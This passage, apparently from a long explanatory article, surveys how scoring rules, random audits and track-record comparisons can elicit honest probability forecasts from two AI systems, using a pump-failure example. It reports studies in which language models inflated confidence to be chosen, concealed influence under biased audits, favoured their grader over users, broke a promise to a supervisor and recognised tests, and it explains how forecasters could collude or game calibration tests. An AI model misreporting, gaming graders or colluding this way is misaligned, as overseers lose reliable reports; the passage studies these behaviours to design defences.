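Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied a similar problem. They asked language models how strongly each part of an input had influenced their answer, and checked a claim by changing that part to see whether the answer changed. When the chance of a check rose with the influence claimed, a simulated system that maximised its expected score concealed the influence of 37% of the parts by reporting zero. A bonus for each part it mentioned made it claim influence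 for parts that had none. When the chance of a check didn't depend on the reports, the system was always truthful. Choosing a tenth of the checks without regard to the reports was enough to make about 98% of its reports truthful.

Five language models followed these incentives closely when given a table of expected payoffs, but much less closely when given only a description of the audit rule. The danger is therefore greater with systems that can work out the payoffs themselves.

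The manager could also remove the incentive to hide by dividing each score by the chance that the report submitted would be checked, as long as that chance is never zero. The manager could then check alarming reports more often, but would have to accept very large payments on the rare occasions when a reassuring report is checked.

### How few checks honesty needs

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) ask how few checks a judge needs to keep agents honest when they want a high grade. In their example, students report their own marks on a home exam, and the teacher can call some of them in for a retake. An AI system that reports what share of a set of questions it can answer correctly is in much the same position as the students.

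If a retake reveals a student's true mark exactly, the best scheme uses a cutoff. Anyone who reports the cutoff or less receives the cutoff mark without a retake. For higher reports, the chance of a retake rises with the report, and a student whose retake contradicts the report gets zero. With a cutoff of 60%, a report of 80% leads to a retake a quarter of the time. A student whose true mark is 50% can expect 0.75 × 80% = 60% from claiming 80%, the same as an honest report would earn. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme that makes honesty a best choice for everyone and never marks down an honest student can improve on this family of schemes. With marks distributed like American SAT scores, the teacher could keep average inflation below 5% by retesting 20% of the students.

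A visit to a pump cannot check a probability this exactly, and retakes can be noisy too, since an honest student may have a bad day and look like a cheat. Applying a proper score to the students who retake the exam, while letting the others keep the marks they reported, does not keep students truthful. Suppose a student's true mark is 50%, the teacher tosses a coin to decide on a retake, and a student who reported *x* and gets *s* in the retake receives 2*sx* − *x*², a close relative of the Brier score. The student's expected grade is *x* − *x*²/2, which keeps rising until *x* reaches 100%, so the student claims a perfect mark. Meir and colleagues prove that, with this score, the teacher can make students report honestly only by checking everyone.

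The manager's random audit of the pumps doesn't have this flaw, because the manager pays the same amount for every unchecked report. When unchecked reports must affect the grade, the teacher has to design the grades with and without a retake together. In one scheme that Meir and colleagues propose, a student who reports *x* faces a retake with probability *x*. The student's grade is *x* + ¼ without a retake and 2*s* − ¾ with one, where *s* is the retake score. If the true mark is *t*, the expected grade is ¼ + *t*² − (*x* − *t*)², which is highest when *x* = *t*. But if true marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, half the students must retake the exam, and the average grade is still about 8 points too high.

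Proper scores, with or without audits, assume that the system has no incentive other than the score. Suppose the manager charges $10,000 times the Brier loss, and a system estimates a 3% chance that the pump will fail. Reporting 5.1%, just enough to make the manager buy the standby, would raise the system's expected charge by $4.41, so a $5 commission on the sale would make the misreport profitable.

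## Removing the systems' reasons to misreport

Even under a proper score, a system can have reasons to misreport other than a commission. Its report can also win it a place or a contract, change what the judge does, or form part of a plan agreed with the other system.

### Being chosen

Suppose a system believes the probability is *q*, and gains a benefit *b* if its report reaches a cutoff that lies *d* above *q*. Overstating by *d* raises its expected Brier loss by *d*². If the manager charges *η* times the loss, the misreport pays whenever

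*b* > *ηd*²

With *η* = 1, a benefit of 0.01 is worth an overstatement of up to 10 percentage points. In the pump example, the charge is $10,000 times the loss, so the $5 commission is worth an overstatement of up to 2.2 points. A system whose belief is between about 2.8% and 5% will therefore report just over 5%. Raising the charge a hundredfold, to $1 million times the loss, narrows that range only tenfold. No finite charge eliminates it, because the system gets the whole benefit at the cutoff, while the expected cost of a small misreport shrinks with the square of its size.

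Zhou and colleagues, who derived this result, tested whether language models behave this way. Six AI agents, built on three models, each contributed to the answers to 200 web-search questions. A coordinator used the two contributions with the highest reported confidence. The researchers held each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When agents gained only from being chosen, they reported confidence an average of 0.218 higher than under a neutral request. Of the reports that had been below the cutoff for being chosen, 95.8% rose above it. Adding a Brier score to the payoff cut the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

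A manager who knows the benefit can cancel it. If B earns $5 whenever the manager buys a standby, the manager can deduct $5 from B's payment each time. B's report then affects B's earnings only through its score. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring and credit the idea to a 2011 paper by Boutilier.

The paper's own method, Audited Pivot Scoring, adds two terms to compensated scoring. A chosen agent gains the value of its contribution if an audit finds the contribution good, and loses the value the other agents lost because it took the place. Suppose one place is worth 1 point, an agent believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right, and its rival reports 65%. The agent could win the place by overstating its chance as 66%. Under compensated scoring, this would lower its expected score by 0.06², or 0.0036. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, it would also lose 0.65 for displacing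 its rival and gain only 0.60 on average, for a total expected loss of 0.0536. Honesty is the best choice under both methods, but the larger penalty helps when agents calculate their expected scores imprecisely.

In a second experiment, the agents could consult a table of the expected payoff from each possible report, but they still chose what to report themselves.

| Payment | Average distance of report from initial confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | Questions where the initial confidences would have given the same ranking |
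|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit plus Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Cancelling the benefit removed nearly all the distortion. The top row also suggests that a Brier score alone protects the judge less as agents get better at working out their payoffs, since 75.3% crossed when they had the table and 51.6% when they didn't. Audited Pivot Scoring did slightly worse than simple compensation on two of the three measures. It did better in simulations where agents misjudged their payoffs. At one level of error, it cut the share of reports that wrongly changed the ranking from 18.6% to 11.2%.

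Both remedies require the manager to know how much the system gains. If the manager deducts $4 for a $5 commission, the remaining $1 still gives the system a reason to overstate by up to one point. When Zhou and colleagues put a 5% error into the deduction, Audited Pivot Scoring produced the right ranking 46.5% of the time and simple compensation did so about 15% of the time. The manager can't deduct a secret commission, so it is safer to get the forecast from a system whose owner doesn't sell standbys.

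### Beating the rival

Even a system with nothing to sell may try to score better than its competitor. When the next contract depends on this one pump, as in the earlier example, B does best to report 1%, just below A's 2%. A can anticipate this and report an even lower number, and so on until both systems report 0%. Neither then gains by raising its report, because the higher report would win only if the pump failed. Both systems therefore tell the manager that there is no risk, although both estimate that there is some.

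*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters are paid partly by a proper score and partly by a bonus for coming first. Forecasters who cared about their rank typically reported more extreme probabilities than they believed. This happens in real contests too. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

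Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best choice if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a system can choose among infinitely many reports, so some misreport must do as well as the truth.

The manager can instead pay each system the difference between its own score and its rival's, as Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in 2004. B can't change A's score, so subtracting it doesn't change B's incentives. For example, A could pay B $10,000 times the amount by which A's Brier loss exceeds B's, with B paying A at the same rate if B's loss is larger.

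| B's report | If the pump fails | If it survives | B's expected payment, believing 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $1,140 | −$60 | $36 |
| 1% | −$197 | $3 | −$13 |

If A assigns a probability of 2%, its expected gain is also $36, so both systems would accept the arrangement. It costs the manager nothing, but the systems must be able to cover their losses.

If the prize is a single contract that the manager can't divide, a lottery can replace the payments. In Witkowski and colleagues' version, B's chance of winning is 50% plus half the difference between the two scores. If B reports honestly, its chance is 55.7% if the pump fails and 49.7% if it survives, so it expects a 50.18% chance overall. If it reports 1% instead, it expects 49.94%.

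The lottery gives the systems no reason to misreport, but the better forecaster is only slightly more likely to win. Under some technical conditions, no other contest between two forecasters over one event could choose the better one more often without giving them a reason to misreport. Over many independent events, the manager can run a lottery on each and give the contract to the system that wins the most. The better forecaster's chance of getting the contract slowly approaches 100%. If B is right about every pump, it takes about 200,000 pumps for B to have a 95% chance of winning. Comparing total scores would take only a couple of hundred, but would again give the systems a reason to misreport. A manager who can pay score differences should therefore do so, and should be wary of promising future work to the system with the better score.

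### Steering the decision

So far, the forecasts have had no effect on whether the pump fails. But a forecast often changes the event it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is far too high because the patient then receives extra care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because the patient does not. The report with the best expected score is exactly 70%. At 70%, the hospital withholds extra care, nine in ten of these patients die, and the expected Brier loss is 0.13. Any higher report gets the patient extra care and has an expected loss of at least 0.41.

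The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment, and then choose the treatment with the lower risk. Each forecast would then assume a fixed treatment. But the hospital gives only one treatment, so it can never score the forecast for the other, and a system can use that unscored forecast to influence the choice.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a system can raise its expected score by misreporting. To apply their numbers to a pump, suppose the manager can repair it in two ways, one with a 50% chance of working and the other with a 25% chance. The manager will choose whichever looks better and give the system a log score for its forecast of that repair. If the system is honest, the manager chooses the better repair, and the system's expected score is −0.69. If it says the better repair has only a 20% chance and honestly reports 25% for the other, the manager chooses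 the worse one and never tests the false 20%. The system's expected score is then −0.56, because the result of a repair with a 25% chance of working is easier to predict than the result of one with a 50% chance.

Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem has no solution with a single forecaster if the judge always takes the action that looks best and uses a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed avoiding the problem by letting the system choose the action and rewarding it in proportion to the result. That could work for the waterworks, whose losses are in dollars, but it is much harder for a judge who can't put a value on every outcome.

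The judge can also choose the action at random. Chen, Kash and others showed in 2011 that this can produce honest forecasts for every action if each action has some chance of being taken. As with random audits, the judge divides the score by the chance of the action taken. Each forecast then has the same weight in the expected score, whichever action looks best, so a system gains nothing by steering the choice. Decision markets, where traders' forecasts for each action determine which one an organisation takes, need the same randomisation. But the judge must take an action that looks bad if it is drawn, and a hospital can't withhold care from patients at random to get honest forecasts.

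Hudson's solution uses a second forecaster. Each system receives its own score on the action taken, minus the average score of the other systems on that action. Making the outcome more predictable raises every system's score equally, so the gain cancels out. Hudson proves that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning no system gains by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the judge chooses the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. The judge must use a suitable decision rule, such as believing the most favourable forecast for each action and then choosing the action that looks best.

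The example of the two repairs shows why the proof works. If both systems falsely give the better repair a 20% chance, the manager chooses the worse one and both systems score zero. If either system switched to an honest 50%, the manager would believe it and choose the better repair, and the honest system would gain an expected 0.22 at the other's expense. Similarly, if both systems exaggerate and give the worse repair a 90% chance, either can gain by correcting its own forecast to 25%. The manager would still choose that repair because of the other system's 90%, and the honest system would gain an expected 1.19.

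Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve the result. A developer is therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident. The systems have less incentive to be honest about actions the judge doesn't take. The judge can strengthen that incentive by choosing at random among several actions, and doesn't need to include any that would be unacceptable.

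Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a judge acted on a neural network's forecasts. Training allowed the network to improve its score by influencing the judge's choice. With ordinary scoring, the network became most accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply, and the judge's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the judge did better. Zero-sum scoring against a slightly different copy of the network also removed manipulation it had already learned, and did so faster than training that only removed the reward for manipulation.

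The theorem assumes that all the systems know the true probabilities, which rules out the kind of dispute the manager faces. Suppose the manager can install the new pump or keep an old one that both systems give a 4% chance of failing. The manager averages the two forecasts for each pump and picks the pump with the lower average, a rule that Hudson's theorem also allows when there are two forecasters. If A and B honestly report 2% and 8% for the new pump, the average is 5%, so the manager keeps the old one. B then expects to gain nothing, because it agrees with A about the old pump. If B instead reports 5.9% for the new pump, the average falls to 3.95% and the manager installs it. B now expects its Brier loss to be 0.0032 lower than A's, an expected gain of $32 if B is paid $10,000 times the difference. B has led the manager to install a pump that B thinks is twice as likely to fail as the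 old one, because B expects A to be wrong about the new pump. Sharing evidence beforehand reduces this incentive by reducing the disagreement.

### Colluding

The proofs so far cover what one system can gain by changing its own report. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, show that forecasters can gain by coordinating their reports. If the manager charges A and B separately for their Brier losses, they can gain by both reporting 5%, the average of their beliefs.

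| Reports | Total loss if the pump fails | Total loss if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| A says 2%, B says 8% | 1.8068 | 0.0068 |
| Both say 5% | 1.8050 | 0.0050 |
| Saving | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

If each system pays $10,000 times its loss, the two save $18 in total by both reporting 5%, whatever the outcome, and can split the saving. The saving is proportional to the sum of the squared distances between each system's belief and the average, so tripling the disagreement makes it nine times as large. The manager sees both systems report 5% and doesn't learn that they disagreed.

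Chun and Shachter prove that every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event allows such a profit whenever the forecasters disagree. A website that collects the forecasts could make this profit without the forecasters' knowledge. It would submit the average in place of each forecast, pay every forecaster what an honest report would have earned, and keep the difference.

The scoring rule affects which number colluding systems will report. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) identifies the shared report that guarantees them the largest gain under many proper scores. Under the log score, A and B would convert their probabilities to odds and report the geometric mean, which is equivalent to a probability of 4.04%. The manager wouldn't buy a standby at that probability. Under the Brier score they would report 5%, which is exactly the manager's threshold.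 A judge who expects collusion can choose the score that makes the systems report the kind of average the judge would have used. However, the judge still doesn't see the separate reports, and so loses the chance to learn which system is more accurate.

Paying the difference between two scores removes the profit, because whatever A and B report, one system's gain is the other's loss. But it also prevents any combined loss. Suppose both believe 3% and their owners share a $5 commission on the standby. With separate charges, if both reported 5.1%, they would lose a total of $8.82, more than the commission. When they are paid only the difference, identical reports always earn zero, so the owners keep the full $5. Score differences are therefore a poor choice when both systems have the same owner or want the same outcome.

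With three or more systems, a group can also take money from those outside it. If each system receives its score minus the average of all three, A and B can still make $6 of their $18 by both reporting 5%, but the money now comes from the third system.

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment could prevent this, but Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found a family of payments that do. With *m* systems and a yes-or-no event, each system receives

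its own score − (*m* − 1)² × the score of the others' average report + *α* × the probability that this average gave to the actual outcome

The score here is one minus twice the Brier loss, and *α* is a constant that must be either negative or at least 4(*m* − 1)². A system can't affect the last two terms, so honesty remains its best individual choice. The size of the second term makes a group's total payment depend only on the average of its members' reports. A and B therefore gain nothing by both moving to 5%, because their average was already 5%. The third term ensures that any change in that average lowers the group's total payment under at least one outcome, so no coordinated misreport is guaranteed to increase that total.

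A group can still gain on average. Suppose three systems all believe 50%. If all three report 100%, each expects to receive 1.5 more than if they had all reported honestly, because each system's payment falls steeply as the others' accuracy rises. The plan is fragile because each system could do better still by secretly reporting 50%. Systems that can make binding agreements, or that are copies of one model, may still carry it out. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper payment for three or more forecasters prevents this.

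### Do trained models respond to payoffs?

All these remedies assume that a system chooses the report with the highest expected payoff. For a language model, the payoff is either a score described in the prompt or a reward used in training. Zhou and colleagues described the payoffs in the prompt, and the models responded to them, but not precisely. Even with a table of payoffs, agents missed the best report 6% of the time under compensated scoring and 13% under Audited Pivot Scoring. Without the table, agents asked again under neutral conditions gave answers that differed from their original confidence by an average of 0.185, so a single report may be a poor guide to what a model believes.

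Training may make models more sensitive to rewards. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and users to test which of them the models were trying to please. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A copy that follows the style its documents attribute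 to the grader can't just be trying to please users. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party in most tests.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

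The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and leadership wanted honesty. When the documents said the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, also showed a much larger gap in the late version.

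This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

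In one respect, a system that seeks reward is the kind of forecaster that scoring theory assumes, so a proper score could keep it honest. But the system responds to the reward it expects, which may differ from the one the manager has announced. If B learned in training that graders like cautious forecasts, it may report 8% whatever reward the manager announces. If it believes that nobody will score a particular report, its honesty on scored reports is little evidence that it will be honest on that one. This is another reason to choose the audited reports at random.

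The manager could also test B by describing different payoffs in separate sessions and checking whether the 8% changes. A large change would show that B's report depends on more than its evidence about the pump. No change would be weaker evidence of honesty, because models can recognise such tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between what graders and users said they wanted, concluded that it was a test, and sided with the users because they thought the evaluator would reward that.

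## Comparing track records and weighting the two systems

Suppose the waterworks has run 1,000 pumps, and each system gave a probability of failure for every pump in advance. The manager might first use this record to test whether B knows anything about pumps. A test of B alone can't show this if B knows how the test works, but comparing B's record with A's often can.

### Why one record can't prove knowledge

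The usual test is calibration. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass it over a long series. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass, whatever the outcomes, by choosing its reports partly at random. For any fixed forecasting rule, there is a sequence of outcomes in which the event happens after every report below 50% and never after the others. No sequence reliably produces this pattern if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%.

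*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result to any test that passes forecasters who report the true probabilities. The proof treats the test as a game between B and Nature. Nature chooses the probabilities that govern the pumps, B chooses its reports, and B wins if it passes. If B knew Nature's choice, it could report those probabilities and pass with a chance of, say, 95%. If Nature chose at random among several sets of probabilities, B could do as well by reporting their average, because the random choice is equivalent to that one averaged set. Since B has a good reply to anything Nature might do, a minimax theorem shows that B also has a single random strategy that works almost as well against everything, and B needs no knowledge of pumps to use it.

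*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of the trick. The manager chooses a benchmark forecast, and B passes if it gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. Ten pumps can fail or survive in 1,024 patterns. B picks one pattern at random, declares it impossible, and raises the benchmark's probabilities for all the others in proportion. B then fails only if the pattern it ruled out occurs, so it passes 99.9% of the time. The manager can't fix this by requiring a much higher probability than the benchmark's, because an expert who honestly agreed with the benchmark would then fail.

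More data doesn't help much either. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that an ignorant forecaster can avoid failing any such test for any length of time it chooses in advance. Shmaya proved that if forecasters report only the probability of the next outcome, practically any test can be manipulated, even with an endless record.

The manager can test B alone by requiring it to report a single failure rate that applies independently to each of the 1,000 pumps. The manager compares this report with the forecast of an imaginary forecaster that starts out treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and so gives every possible number of failures the same probability, 1 in 1,001. B passes if its rate gives the observed number of failures a probability higher than 1 in 1,001. A report of 2% passes if 8 to 34 pumps fail, and a report of 8%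 passes if 57 to 104 fail. However B chooses its rate, there are true rates at which it would very probably fail the test.

This test works because the imaginary forecaster's prediction, an average over all the rates, is unlike the prediction from any single rate. Pomatto proves that a reliable test of one forecaster exists if and only if some average of the permitted forecasts is far from every permitted forecast. The condition fails if B may hedge by saying that the rate is either 2% or 8% and it doesn't know which, because the averages are then permitted forecasts too. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) lets the forecaster hedge at first, but requires it to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. In each case the manager must already know something about how pumps fail. If the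 failure rate differs from pump to pump, a rule that allows only one rate will reject an honest expert.

### Comparing two records

A second forecaster removes the need for this prior knowledge. Suppose that, in the earlier market of sound and poor seals, one system reports 5% for every pump. No test of that system alone should reject it, because 5% is the true probability for anyone who can't see the seals. But a rival that can see them, and reports 2% for sound seals and 8% for poor ones, will fit the outcomes better. After about 300 pumps, the evidence will on average favour the rival by 20 to 1. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, explain that a test can distinguish the average from the actual probabilities when one of the forecasters knows them.

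Their test uses the likelihood ratio, the probability one system gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other gave them. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.08/0.02, or 4, in B's favour. Each survival multiplies it by 0.98/0.92, or 1.065, in A's favour. The table shows the result for 50 pumps.

| Failures among 50 pumps | Chance if A is right | Chance if B is right | Likelihood ratio |
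|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1.5% | 24 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 37% | 7% | 5.5 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 19% | 14% | 1.3 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 6% | 20% | 3.3 to 1 for B |
| 4 | 1.5% | 20% | 14 to 1 for B |
| 5 | 0.3% | 16% | 60 to 1 for B |

To find how many pumps the manager needs, we can add logarithms instead of multiplying. A failure adds ln 4 = 1.386 in B's favour, and a survival adds 0.063 in A's favour. If the true rate is 8%, B gains 0.08 × 1.386 − 0.92 × 0.063 = 0.053 per pump on average. At that average rate, B reaches a ratio of 20 to 1, or ln 20 = 3.0, after about 57 pumps. If the true rate is 2%, A gains 0.034 per pump on average and reaches the same ratio after about 88. Individual records vary widely. Three failures among the first 21 pumps are enough for B, and 48 survivals in a row are enough for A.

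B can't expect to beat an informed rival by randomising. Suppose A's 2% is the true probability for the next pump. The ratio in B's favour will be multiplied by 4 with probability 0.02 and by 0.92/0.98 with probability 0.98. The average of these is exactly 1, and it would be 1 whatever B reported. So if A reports the true probability for every pump, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in B's favour, even if the manager checks it after every pump and B adapts its reports to the record so far.

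Under Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee, if one system knows the true probabilities, then within a fixed number of periods either the test identifies that system or the other system's forecasts were close to the informed system's. The test gives no verdict when the forecasts are close, but then the choice usually matters little. Separating 2% from 2.1% by 20 to 1 would take about 120,000 pumps, and the manager would skip the standby at either probability.

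Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, show that the likelihood ratio is essentially the only sound basis for such a test. They ask for three properties:

- The verdict depends on the forecasts and not on who made them.
- Neither forecaster, judging by its own probabilities, should expect the test to prefer its rival strongly.
- If something happens that one forecaster thought much more likely than the other did, the first must have some chance of coming out ahead.

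Dividing B's likelihood by the sum of the two likelihoods gives a score with all three properties. After one failure, B's score is 80%. Any test that has the first and third properties but differs in substance from this one will violate the second for some pair of forecasters. Even this test can't always reach a verdict. If A and B disagree about the first 50 pumps and agree about every pump after that, the score stops changing after the 50th pump.

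A high ratio shows only that one system did better than the other. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin and two forecasters who report 60% and 10%. Both are wrong, but the test should eventually favour the one who reports 60%. For the pumps, the evidence favours B in the long run whenever the true rate is above 4.4%. If the true rate is 4.5%, a manager who follows B will buy standbys that aren't worth their price. A manager with records of several hundred pumps should therefore also look at the recorded failure rate.

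The calculation also assumes that each system can revise its report after every outcome. If 50 pumps start on the same day and one load of grit destroys four of them, multiplying by 4 for each failure would give 256 to 1 for a single event. When pumps start on the same day, the manager should ask both systems in advance for the probability of several failing together.

### Correcting each system where it fails

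A may be better on some pumps and B on others, and a single ratio for the whole record would hide this. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose grouping cases by the pair of probabilities reported. Among the pumps that A rated at 2% and B at 8%, the failure rate can match at most one of the two forecasts. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test, whatever the others report.

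*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) uses a similar comparison to improve both forecasters. Its algorithm, Reconcile, needs cases with known outcomes that neither system has learned from. With 1,000 such pumps, it would work as follows.

1. Find the pumps on which the systems differ by more than a chosen margin, say 2 percentage points. Separate those that B rates higher from those that A rates higher. Suppose there are 300 of the first kind and 40 of the second.
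2. In each group, compare each system's average forecast with the share of pumps that failed. Suppose that in the group of 300, A's average is 2%, B's is 8%, and 21 pumps, or 7%, failed.
3. Find the system and group for which the squared error, multiplied by the group's share of all pumps, is largest. Here A is 5 points too low on the 300 pumps, so add 5 points to each of A's forecasts for them.
4. Repeat until the systems differ on less than a chosen share of the pumps, say 5%. If every corrected forecast in the large group is now within 2 points of B's, only the 40 other pumps remain in dispute. That is 4%, so the process stops.

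The correction lowers A's average Brier score by the group's share times the squared error, or 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.00075. Every round lowers one system's score by some minimum amount, and no score can fall below zero, so the process must end. For a new pump that resembles the 300, A's corrected forecast is about 7% and B's is 8%, so both now favour the standby.

Roth and colleagues stress that this guarantees agreement but not truth. If both systems report 5% for every pump, they already agree, so Reconcile changes nothing, even if inspecting the seals would improve both forecasts. The guarantee also requires a lot of data when the margin is small. For a margin of 2 points and a disputed share of 5%, their formula gives on the order of 20 million cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. A few hundred pumps can expose a large error like A's, but they can't support the full guarantee.

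In practice, the process seems to finish well within its theoretical limits. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of simple statistical models, using data on topics such as income, credit and reoffending. It took between 1 and 7 rounds, while the theoretical limits averaged about 2,800. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases, and the models became more accurate. But the study counted two forecasts as different only if the gap between them exceeded 20 percentage points, so forecasts of 2% and 8% would not have counted as a disagreement.

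They also combined larger sets of models by reconciling them one after another. This gave better Brier scores than taking a majority vote or picking a model at random. It still performed well when they replaced all but one of the models with random guessers, whereas two or three such replacements were enough to make the majority vote unreliable. On one dataset, however, averaging the forecasts was more accurate than reconciling them.

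### Which number to use in the meantime

The manager may have to decide before either system is far ahead, and can then combine their probabilities in a linear or logarithmic pool. A linear pool is the weighted average of the two probabilities. A logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability. The table starts from equal weights and then weights each system by its share of the total likelihood.

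| Evidence so far | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| One pump survived | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| One pump failed | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| 20 to 1 for A | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 20 to 1 for B | 7.7% | 7.5% |

The linear pool is correct if the manager is sure that one of the two reports is the right number but doesn't know which. Its total log score also never falls more than ln 2, or about 0.69, below the better system's, however many pumps there are. This is because the pool starts with half its weight on each system, so it gives the full record of outcomes at least half the probability that the better system gave it.

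Neither pool can give a probability outside the range from 2% to 8%, and this is a mistake when the systems have independent evidence pointing the same way. Suppose both started at 10%, and separate facts about the pump lowered A's probability to 2% and B's to 8%. A system that knew all the facts would report 1.6%. Pooling is therefore a fallback for when the systems can't share their evidence.

### How weighting can invite misreporting

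If a system wants influence, a rule that gives more weight to better forecasters may not reward honesty. Suppose the weights are equal, A has reported 2%, and B believes 8%. B's expected weight after the next pump is 50.9% if it honestly reports 8%, but 51.0% if it reports 6.1%. The likelihood ratio is the best measure of who has done better, but using it to set the weights gives B a small incentive to report a probability closer to A's.

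In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers study rules that multiply each system's weight by a factor after every outcome. They assume that each system wants the highest expected weight, and prove that honesty is always its best choice if and only if the factor is a proper scoring rule. A factor based on the Brier score is proper. The probability a system gave to the actual outcome is not a proper scoring rule, although its logarithm is. If that probability is the factor and B believes 8%, B's expected factor is 0.85 for reporting 8% and 0.92 for reporting 0%.

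But influence depends on a system's share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that dividing each weight by the total can bring back the incentive to misreport, even under the Brier score. In its example, one expert believes 50% and at least two others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose much of their weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore does best by reporting more than 50%, because it then keeps more weight if the event happens.

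Their solution avoids the division. With *η* as a step size of at most 0.5, each system's new weight is

old weight × (1 − *η* × (its own loss − the weighted average loss))

These weights always add up to one, and each system's weight falls in direct proportion to its own Brier loss. A system therefore gets the highest expected weight after the next pump by reporting its probability honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) makes the same point about linear updates in general.

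Ensuring honesty makes the method learn slowly. Even at the largest step size, one failure raises B's weight only from 50% to 51.4%, whereas the likelihood ratio would raise it to 80%. Freeman and colleagues prove that over 1,000 pumps the method's total Brier loss exceeds the better system's by at most 53. But if B is right, the expected totals are 74 for B and 77 for A, so this bound is too loose to be useful here. On data from a forecasting contest, though, the method's losses were almost the same as those of a standard method that doesn't ensure honesty.

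A system may also care about its weight many rounds ahead. One version of *Follow the Regularized Leader*, a standard family of weighting methods, removes the incentive for large misreports even then. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), the remaining misreports are on the order of one divided by the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 pumps, or half the gap between A and B.

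Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first method that makes honesty strictly best for such systems and still catches up with the best one in the long run. Before each new pump, the method goes back over every past pump, picks one system at random for each, and gives that system a penalty point with a probability of one half plus a quarter of its loss on that pump. The manager then follows the system with fewer points. The proof assumes that each system regards the pumps as independent of one another. The random points also hide small differences in skill. If B is right about 1,000 pumps, the manager will follow it on the next one only about 51% of the time.

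For a dispute like this one, it is better to separate the systems' rewards from the choice of a probability. The manager can reward the systems using a proper scoring rule and use likelihood weights to choose the probability, with no reward for having a higher weight.

### Honest on routine cases, dishonest on the one that matters

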